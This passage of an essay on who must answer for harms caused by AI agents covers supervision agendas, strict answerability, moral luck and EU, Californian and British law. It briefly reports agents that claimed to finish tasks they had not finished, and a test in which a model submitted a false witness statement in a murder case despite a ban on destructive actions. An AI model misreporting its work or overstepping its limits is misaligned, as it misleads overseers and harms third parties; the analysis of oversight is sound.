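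The considerations are necessary because most rules have exceptions that nobody can list in full. The secretary may normally turn down unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is one of the leader's long-standing collaborators. An agent that knows why the rule exists is more likely to recognise such an exception.

Once the agent has worked for a while, the leader compares its records with the agenda and revises the agenda. She may discover commitments that she had never put into words. If she is upset that the secretary turned students away, she evidently cared about seeing them at short notice, although she had not said so.

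Limits and inspection help with different mistakes. If the secretary refuses 60% of students and 10% of everyone else, a sample of a few dozen requests will show the disparity. The same sample will probably miss a single leaked manuscript, but a firm limit could prevent the leak if someone anticipated it. Neither method is much use against a harm that is both rare and unexpected.

Baum and colleagues admit that a company can document an agenda and hold regular inspections without changing anything. They also hold that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if they can't supervise it properly in this way, and they suspect that this applies to current agents. Their evidence includes a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in working agents. Some agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished, so a supervisor who inspects only an agent's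 own reports may learn very little.

### Specification, translation, compliance and inspection

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this kind of supervision can fail, and each points towards someone who has to answer for it:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with the secretary | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The supervisor leaves out something that her role required | The agenda never mentions students | The supervisor |
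| Translation | The system doesn't turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | "Students" comes to mean only people who use that word in their message | The provider of the system |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't keep to the agenda while it works | The secretary sends out a manuscript despite a clear ban | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the results with the agenda | The refusals are in the records, but the leader never looks | The supervisor, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

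The Philadelphia tip shows that one incident can fit several rows. If the instructions didn't forbid the model to submit the form, that omission was a specification failure. But they did forbid it to submit anything destructive, and a false witness statement in a murder case could well count as destructive. In that case, the failure was one of translation if the model misinterpreted the word, or of compliance if it didn't follow the instruction. Inspection probably failed too, because the evidence sat in the logs for ten weeks.

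The distinction matters little to the police, because Anthropic both built the model and ran the test. It would matter more if another company had written the instructions. That company could say the model had disobeyed, and Anthropic could reply that the instructions were vague. On Baum and colleagues' view, both companies can be fully answerable, so neither could excuse itself by blaming the other.

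They limit their account to one human supervising one or more agents, and set aside cases where the supervisor is an institution, several people share the job, or agents negotiate with one another. This leaves out Anthropic's test and much commercial use of agents. A company can also give reasons and revise an agenda, but only if particular employees have the authority to do so, and they don't explain how to choose those employees.

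### Answerability without fault

Suppose the research leader wrote a careful agenda and inspected the records every week, but a confidential draft leaked through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before. None of the four failures was her fault. Baum and colleagues still think she must explain the leak to the collaborator who wrote the draft. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict legal offences, which do not require intention, recklessness or negligence.

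The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that it makes sense to ask people to answer for something only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when they can't foresee the danger. Kiener replies that the leader had the opportunity earlier, when she wrote the agenda. She could take precautions against leaks in general at that point, and the reasons for those precautions were the same as the reasons against this leak. She can therefore tell the collaborator what she did to protect confidential work and why she thought it was enough.

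Kiener's reply explains why the collaborator can question the leader but not a stranger who happened to receive the draft. It also limits who has to answer. If the university had given the leader a finished agenda that she couldn't change, she would have had little chance to take precautions, so the collaborator should question whoever wrote it instead. The loan officers who relay automated refusals are in the same position as that leader.

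The leader can offer a justification or an excuse, deny that the secretary caused the leak, or argue that preventing it was outside her role. If none of these replies is available, she can apologise.

### What the affected person still lacks

The collaborator would benefit from an honest answer about who had the draft, how it got out and what the leader had changed to stop it from happening again. For a missed meeting or a misdirected email, that may be enough.

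But an explanation would not restore the collaborator's credit if a rival published the idea first, or compensate the pedestrian for a broken shoulder. Baum and colleagues leave the question of compensation open. Whoever owes the explanation need not also pay, so an insurer could cover the pedestrian's hospital bill while the people who set the drone's alerts explain the two-second warning.

The affected person may also want someone to blame. That wish is understandable, but nobody owes them that when nobody was at fault. If somebody was, an explanation does not replace blame, and a company shouldn't be able to end the matter with a polite letter.

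Strict answerability has a practical weakness, because the person giving the reasons has a motive to make them sound good. An injured pedestrian may be unable to see the records or judge whether a different alert was possible. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that readable records are not enough, and that people need recognised standing and resources to challenge an answer. An outside investigator who can read the records would help the pedestrian more than a longer letter of explanation.

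### Bad luck and the lorry driver

Strict answerability may seem to punish people for bad luck. Two research leaders could write identical agendas and inspect them equally well, but if one leader's secretary leaks a draft, only that leader has to explain a leak. Philosophers call it moral luck when our judgement of people seems to depend on things beyond their control.

Luckily, the Philadelphia tip landed in spam. If it had reached a detective who spent a week looking for the witness, Anthropic's staff would have had more to explain, and the company might have owed the city money. But the staff would have been no more to blame, because they would have made exactly the same decisions. For the same reason, the instructions are no better just because the tip landed in spam.

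Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal does not eliminate luck. A supervisor no longer depends on the agent happening to behave well on a particular occasion, but she does depend on her agenda happening to cover the cases that arise. An inquiry can keep this luck from determining who deserves blame by asking what she should have anticipated at the time, not what would have prevented the harm.

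Having to explain something is not in itself a punishment, but it can become one if an employer dismisses everyone who has to explain an accident, or if a newspaper treats the request for an explanation as proof of guilt. Strict answerability is therefore fair only when a supervisor who gives a good answer suffers no penalty.

Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears about it is sorry, but the driver feels something that a bystander doesn't, because he was the one who hit the child. Williams called this agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him that it wasn't his fault, but we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. The driver may also want to do something for the family, even though he did nothing wrong.

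Agent-regret is different from guilt, so it is not evidence that the driver was careless. It also does not depend on shared danger. The child's death would weigh on the driver just as much if he had been safe in his cab.

The research leader is somewhat like the driver, because she set the secretary to work and a different instruction would have kept the draft safe. But her connection to the leak is weaker, because she neither sent the message nor knew about it. The supervisor in version three of the drone case is closer to a bystander who tried to help, since the drone would have fallen on the pedestrian whether or not anyone was at the desk.

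Strict answerability is a duty to give other people something they can fairly demand, and they can't fairly demand a feeling. The child's parents have no right to make the driver suffer. But if he refused to speak to them because he had done nothing wrong, he would deny them an account that only he could give. A supervisor can likewise owe an explanation for a harm without owing anyone remorse.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

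In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) suggest that a person of high military or political standing could publicly agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. They have in mind the weapons that Sparrow thought would leave nobody responsible for a massacre. The person would be responsible even if nothing but this agreement connected them to the weapons' actions. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. In return, the person would enjoy the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens don't recommend using such weapons, and argue only that if an army does use them, somebody can take responsibility.

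They argue that people can create a connection just by agreeing to it, as English speakers do when they use the word "chair" for chairs. They admit that scapegoating also assigns responsibility without a causal connection, but think informed consent can make this fair.

Consent can create some kinds of responsibility. A woman who guarantees her friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend doesn't pay. An executive could likewise promise to explain whatever the company's agents do, and the company could promise to pay for any damage. But consent doesn't create blame, which depends on control, knowledge and regard for others. The guarantor did not break the loan agreement, and the executive does not become careless by making a promise.

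Consent also doesn't make it just to punish someone. A court would not allow a mother to serve her son's prison sentence, even if she volunteered. This is a problem for Champagne and Tonkens because they agree with Sparrow that a responsible agent must be open to punishment. Unlike the weapon, their volunteer can suffer, but still wouldn't deserve to suffer for what the weapon did.

The volunteer could still deserve blame for signing. Someone important enough to take responsibility for a system can usually have it tested or refuse to use it, and signing without asking what it might do would be reckless. The same applies to an executive whom a company names as responsible for its agents. The executive should explain even failures that nobody could have prevented, but should be penalized only for neglecting something that could have been done.

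Consent means less when it comes from someone who can't afford to refuse. Suppose a drone supervisor's contract includes the clause "The supervisor accepts responsibility for the outcome of every flight." The supervisor, who earns an hourly wage and has rent to pay, signs it. Champagne and Tonkens rely on prestige to make accepting responsibility attractive, but this supervisor receives none.

Needing the money doesn't cancel every promise a worker makes. Most people work because they need to, and a supervisor who agreed to watch the screen still has a duty to watch it. The supervisor is able to watch and is paid to do so. The clause about outcomes is different because it covers crashes that no supervisor could prevent, and few people with another job available would accept it for the same pay.

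The supervisor's consent is also poorly informed. Nobody can list everything a learning system might do, but a general or an executive can at least order tests, read the results and arrange insurance, while a new employee with a contract to sign can do none of this. The clause shows that the company expected accidents and wanted someone else to answer for them, so it is stronger evidence of the company's responsibility than of the supervisor's.

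### Duties to watch and to pay in law

The law can require one person to watch a machine and another to pay for its mistakes, without deciding that either is morally to blame. Recent rules in the European Union, California and Britain do this in different ways.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or lending, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda written in advance can help meet these requirements for AI agents.

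Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and they fall on the provider or the organisation using the system, not on an employed supervisor. The Act doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the supervisor or a national court from convicting them of negligence. But after an accident, the supervisor could argue that the company broke the rules by failing to provide a stop button or adequate training.

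Under the original Act, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027. Anyone who relies on the article after an accident therefore has to check whether it applied to that kind of system when the accident happened.

Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues also note that it isn't clear whether writing a detailed agenda for an agent could count as a substantial modification. If it did, organisations would have a reason to write shorter and vaguer agendas.

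Article 86 comes closer to strict answerability. It gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation makes certain serious decisions about them based on a high-risk system's output, and they don't have to show that anyone was at fault. This could help someone whose loan application a bank has refused, but it would be of little use to a pedestrian under a drone, because nobody made that kind of decision about the pedestrian.

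California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants in civil lawsuits who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The law slightly increases a supervisor's exposure to sanction by removing one excuse, but it doesn't make anyone pay regardless of fault. The injured person would usually sue the supervisor's employer, which has more money.

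AB 316 fits the philosophical arguments well. A machine's autonomy doesn't excuse the people who released it or gave it instructions, though a lack of control or foresight may. Courts may still have to decide whether an employee who only watches a system is "using" it.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in a vehicle and could drive it, but is not driving because an approved self-driving feature is switched on. If the vehicle speeds or jumps a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge is not guilty of the driving offence. The company behind the feature must answer to the regulator instead. If the vehicle injures someone, its insurer pays them under a 2018 law and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

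The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must still handle matters such as insurance, and must take over the driving when the vehicle gives enough warning. Anyone who ignores that warning becomes responsible for the driving again once the time to respond runs out.

More importantly, a feature counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to step in. Rafaela Vasquez would not have had this immunity in Uber's test car, because the company relied on her to watch the road and brake. Amira and Ben would not have it either if their buses depended on them to press the stop button. British law protects people from punishment for the machine's driving only when it also frees them from the duty to watch. An employer who relies on a supervisor to watch therefore can't use this law to claim that nobody needed to.
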